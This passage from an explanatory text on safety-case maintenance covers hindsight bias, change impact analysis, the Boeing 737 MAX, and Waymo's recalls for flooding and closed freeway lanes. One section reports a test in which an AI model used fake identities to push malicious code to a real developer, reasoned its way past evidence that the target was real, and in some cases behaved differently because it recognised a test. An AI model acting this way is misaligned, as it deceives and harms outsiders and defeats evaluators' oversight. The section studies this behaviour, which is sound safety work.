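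CAST could turn up causes that no safety case mentions. Perhaps the staff in Michigan had never heard about the autumn citations, or managers were pressing them to answer quickly. Tracing through the safety case would miss both causes unless the case included claims about staff briefings or workload. But CAST ends in a set of flaws and recommendations, and doesn't show which safety claims the company can no longer make. The two methods work fairly well together because CAST supplies rival explanations that nobody writing the safety case would have thought of, and the safety case shows which evidence each explanation would undermine. For a component failure such as a cracked bolt, root-cause analysis may be enough.

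### Replaying an AI model's misconduct

Engineers can rerun a car's software on the same data many times. Researchers can do something similar with an AI model that writes its own plans, although the results are harder to interpret.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well several models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 ran without the safeguards the company adds to its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that affected real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the worst of these, it tried to get malicious code into an unconnected developer's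 software project and used false identities to push for the code to be accepted. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that it caused no real-world harm.

The testers came close to naming the assumption they had relied on. They had not told the models to refrain from deceiving people. According to Cyber Daily, AISI explained that until then nobody had clearly shown that models with alignment training, which is training to make a model act as its developers intend, needed this instruction. In safety-case terms, the claim was that the test would not affect outsiders, and it rested partly on the models' alignment training.

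The training may have failed to prevent the attack because Mythos 5 took the developer for part of the simulation. In August the researchers did not yet know how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If this explanation is right, the model should stop attacking when it has the information that its target is real.

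Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added between zero and 16 statements indicating that the developer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet connection was real. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator generated the responses, so nothing reached the real internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of editing. Separately, they asked the model directly whether the attack would harm a real person.

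With about four statements added, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack was harmful and outside the exercise. It kept attacking in every replay, even with all 16 statements added. Anthropic ran its own replays from several points in the original run, and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports the results.

| Starting point and change | What Mythos 5 did |
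|---|---|
| Early in the run, no change (Anthropic) | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Early, with a note in its earlier reasoning that it might harm real people (Anthropic) | Began the attack in 13% |
| Middle or late in the attack, no change (Anthropic) | Stopped in 2% |
| Middle or late, edited to show that the developers were real (Anthropic) | Stopped in 5% |
| Just before submitting the code, 16 statements added (AISI) | Continued in 25 of 25 |
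| The same, plus a section saying not to attack (AISI) | Continued in 3 of 25 |

Adding the missing information made a large difference before the attack began and almost none afterwards, so its absence can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" explains this pattern. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the early edit changed the model's own reasoning while AISI's edits changed a summary of facts, and a model may give more weight to a worry in its own words. Inserting an identical note at each point would separate the effect of timing from the effect of wording.

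The last two rows are the most useful for assessing AISI's own assumption. The model continued in every replay with sixteen facts, but stopped in most replays with one prohibition. With only 25 replays each, the 95% confidence intervals for the continuation rate are wide but far apart, at least 86% without the prohibition and between 3% and 31% with it. Explicit instructions seem to have been necessary after all, though they weren't fully reliable. The researchers note that such limits would often appear in a model's opening instructions and not in a summary, so the rate in practice could differ.

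Järviniemi and colleagues think that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whichever conclusion let it carry on with its task. When they asked whether the developer was real, it often gave reasons that proved nothing. For instance, it inferred that the developer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Less capable models from the same company gave fewer bad reasons, so a simple lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers concede that their evidence about the cause is indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

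A configuration error in the test could also explain the misconduct. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the instructions in some exercises prohibited the intended route. A model with no permitted routes left might try forbidden ones. If this error fully explained the misconduct, it should appear only in the faulty exercises. But in 100 other simulated scenarios built by AISI, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the next highest rate, at 32%, and the other six models ranged from 0% to 8%. The behaviour therefore did not depend on the faulty instructions. However, every scenario began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, so these results don't rule out that repeated failure at the task makes the behaviour more likely. Running the same scenarios without that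 history would be a simple way to check.

A low score in these scenarios can also mislead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the reasons it gave for holding back were mainly practical obstacles. Someone who took the 0% as evidence of restraint would be making a new unwritten assumption that the obstacles will still be there next time.

Replays also depend on the model not recognising them as replays. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation. In the 100 scenarios, it stated in 89% of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved better because they recognised a test.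 AISI's caution seems right. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so far more often, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

### Hindsight bias

Once people know how something turned out, they overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and in experiments it persists even when people try to ignore what they know. When investigators trace a failure, it can distort which assumption they blame and how they judge whoever made it.

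The feature that can make a car drive off while children are boarding a bus had a good record and a sensible purpose before the August release, although it sounds reckless now. Whether Waymo's engineers should have seen the danger depends on the information they had when they changed the prediction method, and particularly on whether anyone checked which other features used the predictions. Documents from that August could settle this, and they are more reliable than recollections from December.

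Suppose a safety case contains 200 assumptions, each with an independent 1% chance of proving false within a year. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A failure somewhere was therefore likely, but the assumption that failed looked no weaker beforehand than the other 199. An investigator who finds it obviously weak is probably judging it by the outcome.

A company can check whether the failed assumption should have been caught by giving the old safety case to reviewers who haven't heard about the failure and asking them to pick out the ten weakest assumptions. If most of them choose the one that failed, its writers should have caught it. If nobody does, closer reading would not have prevented the failure, and the company needs another way to find similar assumptions.

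AISI's researchers faced a version of this problem when they classified the model's reasons as invalid, because they already knew that the developer was real. They could rule out the coding-assistant file as evidence without that knowledge, since a human developer who uses AI tools would explain the file equally well. It is harder to dismiss Mythos 5's occasional argument that the exercise must have a reliable solution and that the outside developer must therefore be part of it. Exercises of this kind normally do have a solution, and this one lacked a permitted route only because somebody had made a mistake. The argument was still a poor basis for attacking a stranger, but it would have looked less foolish before anyone knew about the mistake.

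The opposite error is to describe a failure in so much detail that nobody could have predicted it. Cruise's staff called their crash, in which one car threw a pedestrian into the path of another, an "insane hypothetical". That collision was hard to foresee, but the failed assumption was the much more ordinary one that a car that has just hit something can drive away before anyone has looked underneath. People could have questioned that assumption without imagining this particular collision.

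## Finding what else depended on the failed assumption

Engineers often rely on the same assumption in several places, so if it turns out to be false, repairing only the claim that failed may not be enough. The assumption may also support claims that haven't failed yet. It may be why somebody rated a hazard as moderate instead of severe, and that rating can determine how much testing and backup equipment the design needs. A false assumption can therefore explain why a machine has only one sensor, or why nobody ran a particular test.

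Change impact analysis means finding every claim, test result and design decision that depends on something that has changed or proved false.

### Following the links

In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Tim Kelly and John McDermid, safety engineers at the University of York, set out a five-step procedure for handling a failed assumption. Three steps find the parts of the safety case it affects, and two repair them.

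The first step is to recognise that something challenges the safety case. This can be hard, because the change may be small and gradual. Kelly and McDermid give the example of British train drivers who hear a warning buzzer so often that they cancel it by reflex. The assumption that drivers act on the warning is no longer true, even though nothing on the train has changed.

The engineer then finds the matching element in the diagram of the argument, puts a cross over it and follows its links. If the element is a piece of evidence, the engineer traces the challenge up to the claims that the evidence supports. A challenge to an assumption spreads further, because the engineer must trace it down to all the narrower claims and their evidence, and then back up from each.

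This deliberately marks too many elements, so the engineer then decides which ones are really damaged. Kelly and McDermid advise recording the reason for each decision that an element is unaffected, because wrongly clearing one can hide any damage further along the same path.

The last two steps are to choose a repair and to rebuild the argument from the highest damaged claim down to the evidence. The repair can cause further damage, so it goes through the same procedure.

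In Kelly and McDermid's example, a nuclear reactor's shutdown system has to respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the program code put the slowest possible response at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The 2.7-second claim is no longer supported, but the 5-second claim may still hold, because the tests support it separately and leave a wide margin. Kelly and McDermid think the company could accept the weakened safety argument for a while, but that the best repair is probably to rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. The tests are weaker evidence than the margin suggests, because they only timed the cases that the testers tried.

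### Sensitivity analysis and safety contracts

Following links shows what is connected to a false assumption, but not how much each connection matters. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, in *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, proposed a way to measure this with fault trees. A fault tree breaks an unwanted event down into the combinations of component failures that could cause it, and gives each failure a probability. For each component, they calculate how far that probability could rise before the whole system missed its safety target:

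sensitivity = (highest tolerable probability − current probability) / current probability

Confusingly, the most sensitive component is the one with the lowest number, because it has the least room to get worse.

Researchers calculated how much less reliable components of a hypothetical aircraft's wheel brakes could become before the system missed its safety target. The chance that a computer fault stops the braking commands has to stay below 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per flight, and the estimate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The component with the smallest margin is a monitor that can stop the commands by itself if it wrongly reports a failure. Its failure probability could rise by about 39 times its current value. The electronics in either of the two control channels could become nearly a thousand times less reliable, because the other channel would usually still work.

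The engineers record each result in a safety contract. The monitor's contract guarantees that the system meets its target on four conditions: only the monitor gets worse, its failure rate stays within a set limit, its failures remain independent of other components' failures, and the fault tree's logic doesn't change. If service data show that the monitor fails more often than expected but within the limit, the engineers update the figure and leave the rest of the argument unchanged. If the rate exceeds the limit, they have to trace how it affects the higher-level claims that depend on it.

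After an unexpected failure, conditions such as independence may matter more than the limits on failure rates. Each brake channel fails on about 2.17 × 10⁻⁴ of flights, so if the failures are independent, both fail on about 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. If one channel failure in six has a cause that also disables the other channel, both fail on about 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ of flights, which misses the target even though neither channel has become less reliable. An engineer who only compared each channel's failure rate with its limit would find nothing wrong. The method also needs probabilities, which are seldom available for assumptions such as how road crews place cones.

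Other work has aimed to automate the search. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) suggested labelling each piece of evidence with the versions of the documents it was based on. If the software design is now at version 1.1 and an analysis used version 1.0, a tool could flag the analysis as out of date, but no such tool had yet been built or tested. In *ACCESS*, Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) built a prototype that traces changes in design documents through to the safety argument, and demonstrated it on an underwater robot. They describe the usual practice as mostly manual. *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, 2018) called safety contracts promising but described this finding as preliminary.

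These tools can only follow recorded links, and Jaradat and colleagues call implicit dependencies a major challenge. Even a careful diagram of the argument usually leaves out links between pieces of evidence, such as when a fault tree takes its failure rates from another analysis. Tracing links also won't reveal that the design lacks a backup for when an assumption fails.

The best way to find dependencies missing from the safety case may be to ask the designers what they would have done differently had they known that the assumption was false. If one of them answers "we'd have fitted a second sensor", the decision to fit only one depended on the assumption. Minutes of meetings where someone proposed a test or a backup and was overruled are also worth reading, especially if the designers have left.

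### The freeway case with unreliable markings

Suppose the invented freeway company learns that closures are not always marked in a way its cars recognise. It crosses out that assumption and goes through the rest of its safety case.

| Part of the safety case | Does it still stand? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects work zones missing from its map | No | This holds only for closures with recognisable markings |
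| Tests on 300 staged and 20,000 simulated work zones | In part | They still show that the car detects properly marked work zones |
| After detecting a work zone, the car stays out of closed lanes | Doubtful | The car works out where the closed lane begins from the same cones |
| The car's route avoids planned closures | Yes, but the company has to reconsider how many errors it accepts | The map doesn't depend on cones, but the company tolerated gaps in it because the car would see them |
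| A car that enters a closed lane stops and gets help | No | A car that hasn't recognised the closure has no reason to stop |
| Remote staff answer within 20 seconds | For now | The drills didn't involve markings, but a more cautious car would call more often |

The rescue claim is the easiest to overlook because it seems to be about brakes and remote staff. Three of the safety case's four apparently separate protections depend on the car recognising the closure. An emergency repair that is both unannounced and badly marked can defeat all four.

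This can greatly change the estimated failure rate. Suppose the company had estimated that its map misses one closure in 50 and that the car fails to recognise one in 100 of those. One closure in 5,000 would then get past both. But if the car fails to recognise one in five of the closures missing from the map, because so many of them are emergency repairs, one closure in 250 would get past both, which is 20 times as many.

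The table still leaves out what the company decided not to do, and the company would find those decisions only by asking about them. For example, it may have turned down a live feed from transmitters on the road crews' trucks because the cars' sensors seemed good enough, or left dirty and fallen cones out of its tests because the manual forbids them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous model, and in some conditions they tend to push the nose up. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly soon after take-off. Both aeroplanes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

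Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly notice an unwanted MCAS command and counter it. It also assumed that, if the commands continued, pilots would recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow the existing procedure, which includes switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) notes that guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed such assumptions, and that Boeing used them across all its models.

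Boeing had evidence against the assumption before the crashes. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's documents gave about 4 seconds as typical. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found the slow response mentioned in at least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018, but found no record that Boeing had told the FAA. The programme's former chief engineer told the committee he had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if pilots didn't intervene. The simulator result also showed that a trained pilot might intervene too late.

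Boeing's hazard rating depended directly on this assumption. Boeing classified unwanted MCAS activation as "major", meaning that it might reduce the crew's control or add to their workload. The two more serious categories were "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

The rating in turn affected the choice of sensors. The aeroplane had two sensors measuring its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure explains that a "major" hazard didn't require a backup sensor. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. At a review the following June, Boeing staff discussed false readings and saw no need for a redesign. Boeing later explained that its experts had expected the crew to manage.

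The simulator tests had a related flaw. Boeing moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would, but left out the sensor fault that would trigger MCAS in flight. Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to test the response to MCAS whatever the cause. On the real flights, the same fault also made the control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. These distractions made a quick response less likely, but the pilots in the simulator never faced them.

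In March 2016 Boeing changed MCAS to work at lower speeds and increased its maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The NTSB reports that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and Boeing kept the same rating. But Boeing didn't redo its analysis of single and multiple failures, according to a presentation it gave the FAA after the first crash. Boeing had also treated repeated activation as no worse than a single one. Both decisions may have looked reasonable because Boeing assumed the crew would promptly cancel every command, in which case the number of commands would hardly matter.

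Boeing also obtained the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the flight manual, and most pilots first heard of it after the first crash. Boeing's reasoning was that any MCAS fault would look like a familiar runaway stabiliser, so pilots didn't need to know what was causing it. Cost also played a part. A 2013 Boeing email warned that emphasising MCAS as a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact". The reasoning was circular, because Boeing didn't train pilots for an MCAS fault on the expectation that they would respond well, but they were less likely to respond well without training.

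A reviewer who saw the whole argument could have traced the assumption from the rating to the sensor, the tests and the manual, but the FAA's reviewers mostly saw separate pieces. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts that the FAA commissioned from several countries' aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the documents Boeing submitted had not evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" (quoted by Reuters). Boeing and the FAA both concluded after the first crash that Boeing had broken no rules, so following the rules did not guarantee that anyone had checked these links. The FAA's (2021) summary of its later review of the aeroplane listed the single sensor and the repeated commands first among the safety issues.

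### Relying on pilots again

The first crash, of Lion Air Flight 610, killed 189 people on 29 October 2018. MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times. On the same aeroplane's previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault and landed safely. The captain switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The procedure could work, but the NTSB notes that even this crew didn't respond as Boeing had assumed.

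In an emergency order on 7 November, the FAA told pilots to follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure if the stabiliser moved by itself and any of nine other signs appeared. The FAA left MCAS out of the order because it thought an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House committee that the signs didn't clearly identify an MCAS failure and that the order should have required training. On 10 November, after many requests from airlines, Boeing sent them a description of how MCAS worked.

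Pilots now knew more than the Lion Air crew had, which should have improved their chances, but the temporary remedy still depended on them recognising the fault and responding in time. The committee's staff asked Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, whether the single sensor and other discoveries after the crash had worried him. He said they had not, because the design "was based on pilot intervention and action". In change impact analysis terms, he hadn't traced the challenge from the assumption about pilots to the design decisions that depended on it.

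In December 2018 the FAA estimated the danger of leaving MCAS unchanged. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that the agency forecast more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aeroplanes, even with the emergency order in place. The committee gives the fleet's life as 30 years, and Good Morning America as about 45. FlightGlobal notes that the FAA completed the analysis months before the second crash. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and let the aeroplanes keep flying.

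The estimate depended heavily on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. As a rough calculation, fifteen crashes among 4,800 aeroplanes over 30 years is about one crash per 9,600 aeroplane-years. If about 350 aeroplanes flew for the seven months until July, they would accumulate some 200 aeroplane-years, so the chance of another crash before the fix was about 2%. The chance would be nearly 20% if one pilot in ten failed to respond correctly, and about 65% if half did.

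| Pilots who fail to respond correctly | Approximate chance of a crash before July 2019 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 19% |
| 1 in 2 | 65% |

One of the two crews known to have faced the fault had crashed. Two flights are too few to establish a rate, and people were looking at them only because of the crash. Still, they were a good reason to try more pessimistic figures than one in 100.

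Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The flight data suggest that its crew used the switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. By then the stabiliser was forcing the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before impact, they seem to have reconnected the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. So it was not enough for pilots to know the procedure and start it.

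### How widely to generalise

After the Lion Air crash, one could define the failed assumption very narrowly, as the belief that this crew would cope with this faulty sensor. The remedy would then be a new sensor and a reminder to pilots. One could also conclude, much more broadly, that nobody can rely on pilots to respond correctly to any failure. Acting on that conclusion would ground every airliner, and some passengers would travel by road instead, which is more dangerous.

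The NTSB took a position between these extremes, recommending reviews only where the reason for the failure might be present. It recommended that Boeing review every 737 MAX safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an unwanted movement of the flight controls, and take into account all the alerts that might appear at the same time. It wanted the makers of all other large airliners certified in the United States to do the same, because they had worked under the same FAA guidance. It also asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators.

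An earlier accident already supported defining the assumption this broadly. In 2009 an Airbus A330, Air France Flight 447, crashed in the Atlantic after its airspeed probes became blocked. French investigators concluded that the series of failure messages had not helped the crew identify the problem quickly. The NTSB saw a similarity in how the pilots responded to several alerts at once, although the A330 came from another manufacturer and the fault was in another kind of sensor. A search limited to MCAS, or even to Boeing aircraft, would have missed this accident.

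The freeway company faces the same choice. It could conclude that one crew left a gap in the cones, that crews don't always mark closures as the manual requires, or that people working on roads don't reliably follow official manuals. The third conclusion would also cast doubt on how the cars handle temporary traffic lights and police officers' hand signals. If the company stops at the first conclusion, it will probably fix how the software handles gaps, and its cars will then meet a closure marked with barrels or a parked truck. But it may delay fixing the known problem if it goes straight to the third, because it could spend months re-examining parts of the car that work well.

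The company could settle much of this by picking 60 temporary traffic lights at random from its cameras' footage and comparing them with the manual. If all 60 comply, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 of the others break the rules. If several don't comply, the wider version is at least partly true, and the company should look at hand signals next. The sample has to come from the roads the cars use and the hours they drive, or the company will be relying on another untested assumption.

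## Choosing between redesign, restriction, more testing and a weaker claim

Once a company knows which assumption failed and what depended on it, it can respond in five ways. It can restrict the system's use so that the assumption becomes true again, redesign the system so that it no longer needs the assumption, or have the system detect when the assumption is false and respond safely. It can also gather better evidence or weaken the safety claim. Most repairs combine several responses, and the combination usually changes as engineers learn more about the failure.

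The invented freeway company, whose cars relied on crews marking every closure recognisably, could do any of the following.

| Response | Example | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict use | Keep the cars off freeways at night | The company can tell in advance where the assumption will fail, and can keep the cars away |
| Redesign | Let a car use a lane only after a live feed confirms that it is open | The claim holds even if the old assumption is false, and the new design's assumptions are sounder |
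| Detect and respond | Have a car slow down and call for help if no other traffic is using its lane | The car notices in time, by some means other than the one that failed, and has a safe way to respond |
| Gather evidence | Survey 500 real closures | Nobody yet knows whether, or where, the assumption is false |
| Weaken the claim | Claim at most one incursion per 2 million freeway miles | The weaker claim still supports the top claim, and the remaining risk is acceptable |

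### Restricting use

A restriction is usually the fastest response, because the company can impose it before it knows why the system failed. It works best when the danger arises at known times and places. After Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, the school district wanted the company to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo could have done this with a map and a timetable, without improving how its cars respond to buses. But school buses also stop on streets far from any school, so the restriction would have prevented only some of the passings.

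The freeway company has a similar difficulty, and has to count failures as well as encounters before it decides when to restrict its cars. Suppose they met 1,000 closures last year, 800 of them at night, and drove into ten. If five of those ten incursions happened by day, because daytime closures are more often hurried emergency repairs, a night-time ban would prevent only half the incursions, even though it would avoid 80% of the closures.

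A restriction can also move the danger elsewhere. A car barred from freeways takes ordinary streets, where it meets more pedestrians and cyclists, so the company needs evidence that the extra driving there is safe enough. When the company imposes a restriction, it should also write down the conditions for lifting it. Otherwise, when the restriction ends tends to depend on how much money the company is losing.

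On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The company imposed a restriction the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed in May. Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, its safety board decided on a recall covering 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems.

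The car had detected the water, so better detection alone would not have solved the problem. The failed assumption was probably that slowing down is a safe enough response to water of unknown depth, though Waymo did not put it that way. The restriction left this assumption in place but made the cars depend on it less often. It also added an assumption, that the weather controls and maps identify the roads likely to flood. A burst water main on a dry day could make that assumption false.

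Waymo defined the recalled product as the driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026", so a system with a narrower permitted scope counted as a different product. This fits how safety cases work, but it makes it easy to forget that a car may still drive into the water if the restriction fails to keep it away.

In May Waymo was still developing the final remedy and gave no date for it. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator, NHTSA, confirmed that every affected vehicle had the interim remedy and required an amended report describing the final one. An obvious option would be for the car to stop or turn round whenever it cannot establish that the water is shallow. It would then need a reliable way to tell a flood from a wet road, because otherwise it would stop on fast roads after ordinary rain.

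### Redesign and safe detection

Redesign is the strongest response if it leaves the claim true whether or not the old assumption holds. The Boeing 737 MAX relied on pilots to counteract its flight-control software after a single sensor failed. A design that compares two sensors, and switches that software function off when they disagree, relies on pilots much less. It assumes that the two sensors won't fail in the same way at the same time, but engineers can investigate that more easily than they can predict how a startled crew will behave.

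The new assumptions aren't always better. If the freeway company relied on transmitters in the road crews' trucks, its cars would depend less on how crews place cones and more on whether they switch the transmitters on. A crew in too much of a hurry to set out its cones properly may forget the transmitter as well. The company can limit the damage by having cars use a lane only after confirmation that it is open. A forgotten transmitter then leads to a detour, rather than the incursion that would result if cars treated silence as "open".

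Sometimes a company can't stop an assumption from failing, and the best it can do is notice in time. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers 29 metres every second. If the software takes half a second to react and the car then brakes at a moderate 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 155 metres to stop. Braking at 5 metres per second squared cuts this to about 99 metres but makes a rear-end collision more likely. The invented car that drove through a gap in the cones had detected the work zone 140 metres ahead, so it could have stopped in time only by braking hard. Stopping in an open freeway lane is also dangerous, so "stop when unsure" is a worse rule there than on a quiet street.

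The detection also has to work when the original safeguard has failed. A car that hasn't recognised a closure needs some other cue, such as the absence of other traffic in its lane for the past kilometre. When one car enters a closed lane, the company can also bar the rest of the fleet from that stretch of road within minutes, even before anyone understands what went wrong, but this doesn't protect people in front of the first car.

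### More evidence or a weaker claim

Further testing makes sense when nobody knows whether an assumption is false, or how often it fails. It can't restore an assumption that a failure has already refuted. Once a car has met a gap in the cones, simulating another 10,000 closures without gaps can't show that crews never leave one. A survey of real closures might still support a narrower assumption, for instance that crews leave no gap wider than 15 metres in a line of cones that is otherwise complete. Until the results are in, the company needs a restriction, because road workers would otherwise bear the risk that the narrower assumption is also false.

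Weakening the claim doesn't change the car, but it can be the honest choice if the original claim was stronger than safety required. For example, the company may not need to claim that "the car never enters a closed lane" if a car does so very rarely, at walking pace, and then stops. But suppose its cars drive 20 million freeway miles a year and it now claims at most one incursion per 2 million miles. That allows up to ten driverless cars a year to drive in among road crews, and the company has to argue that this is acceptable to people who never chose to take part.

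The engineers also have to check the higher-level claims in the safety case. If the claim about rescuing a car from a closed lane assumed that such calls would be very rare, handling ten a year may require more remote staff. The engineers should base the new rate on how much risk is tolerable, not on the incident log.

### Why a patch can leave the assumption in place

Engineers naturally begin by making the system handle the case that failed, but this can leave the failed assumption in place. The freeway company's car drove through an 11-metre gap between cones, so a quick patch would treat any two cones less than 12 metres apart as one continuous barrier. The car would then stay out of the closed lane in a replay of the incident, but only because the software tolerates a wider gap. The safety argument would still assume that crews mark the edge of a closed lane with objects that the software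 can join into a line.

Engineers can check a patch by redrawing the affected part of the argument with the patch included and seeing whether the assumption is still there. If it is, someone should ask how else it could be false. Crews might use barrels instead of cones, a lorry might have knocked the cones flat, or the only marking might be a parked truck with a flashing arrow. If the engineers conclude that the car would still drive in, they have dealt with only one incident and should not restore the claim.

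The patch may still be worth installing, because a lasting redesign could take months and the patch will prevent most incursions if gaps in the cones account for most of them. But a rule that joins distant cones will sometimes join unrelated ones, such as cones on opposite sides of an exit, and the car will brake for a barrier that isn't there. The bigger danger is that managers will lift the restriction because the patch works well in the replay.

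### Redesigning the tests

Before the company can trust new tests, it has to find out why the system passed the old ones. The freeway company's tests included no gaps in the cones, and Boeing's simulator sessions included no sensor fault. Other test programmes present only one hazard at a time, or give the planning software perfect information about where every cone is. Some use the wrong pass criterion, so a car can enter an empty closed lane and still pass because it hit nothing. Adding the failed case to the old tests doesn't correct any of these faults.

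A new test, like a replay, should first make the old software fail. Otherwise, a pass by the new software isn't evidence that the problem is fixed. Engineers also have to repeat the test, because sensor readings and timing vary slightly from run to run. If the old software enters the lane in 30% of attempts, a new version that fixes nothing would still pass three attempts in a row about 34% of the time, and ten in a row about 3%.

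The engineers then create a family of variations on the case. They might vary five features: the width of the gap, the type of marker, the light, the position of the closed lane, and a second hazard such as a stalled truck. With four settings for each, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations, which the engineers can run in a simulator but not on a test track. A carefully chosen set of 16 can include every possible pair of settings, which is enough to expose any failure that depends on only two features. But it contains only a quarter of the possible combinations of three settings, so it could easily miss a failure that needs a wide gap, darkness and a stalled truck together. The family should also include open lanes with a few stray cones, to show whether the new software is too cautious.

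How far the family extends depends on how the company has worded the failed assumption. In November 2026 a Waymo car tried to pass a California Highway Patrol vehicle that was running a "traffic break". As Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, a patrol car does this by weaving slowly across all the lanes with its lights on, typically so that crews can clear the road ahead. The road beyond the patrol car is in effect closed, but no cones or signs mark the closure. Nobody will think to test this situation if the assumption is about gaps between cones, but it belongs in the family if the assumption is that the car can tell when it may not use a lane.

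Some cases should stay hidden from the developers, who may otherwise unintentionally fit the software to the examples they can see. A separate team should hold back whole types of case, such as every closure marked with barrels or every closure from one city. Picking hidden cases at random doesn't help much, because a hidden case with a 10-metre gap is nearly the same as a visible one with an 11-metre gap. If the new software handles 98% of the visible cases but only 70% of the hidden ones, the developers have mostly fitted it to the visible cases. Once they have studied a hidden case, the testers need to replace it.

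### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the spring of 2026, received new software in June, and drove into closed lanes again in the autumn. The company described the spring incidents in its filings with NHTSA on recall 26E035. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) covers the November recall, 26E086, and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) also quotes from it. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) covers the state's response.

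| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | In Phoenix, a car drives past ramp-closure signs into a planned work zone |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| 20 April | Waymo begins its review, which leads to limits on freeway driving until new operational measures are in place |
| 18 May | In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, until it has found and addressed the root causes |
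| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on recall 26E035, covering 3,871 driving systems |
| 16 June | Waymo begins installing new software |
| 25 June | Freeway service begins to resume |
| 29 June | All the driverless vehicles have the new software |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" |
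| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| By 18 November | Waymo withdraws from freeways nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files recall 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles, without a final remedy |

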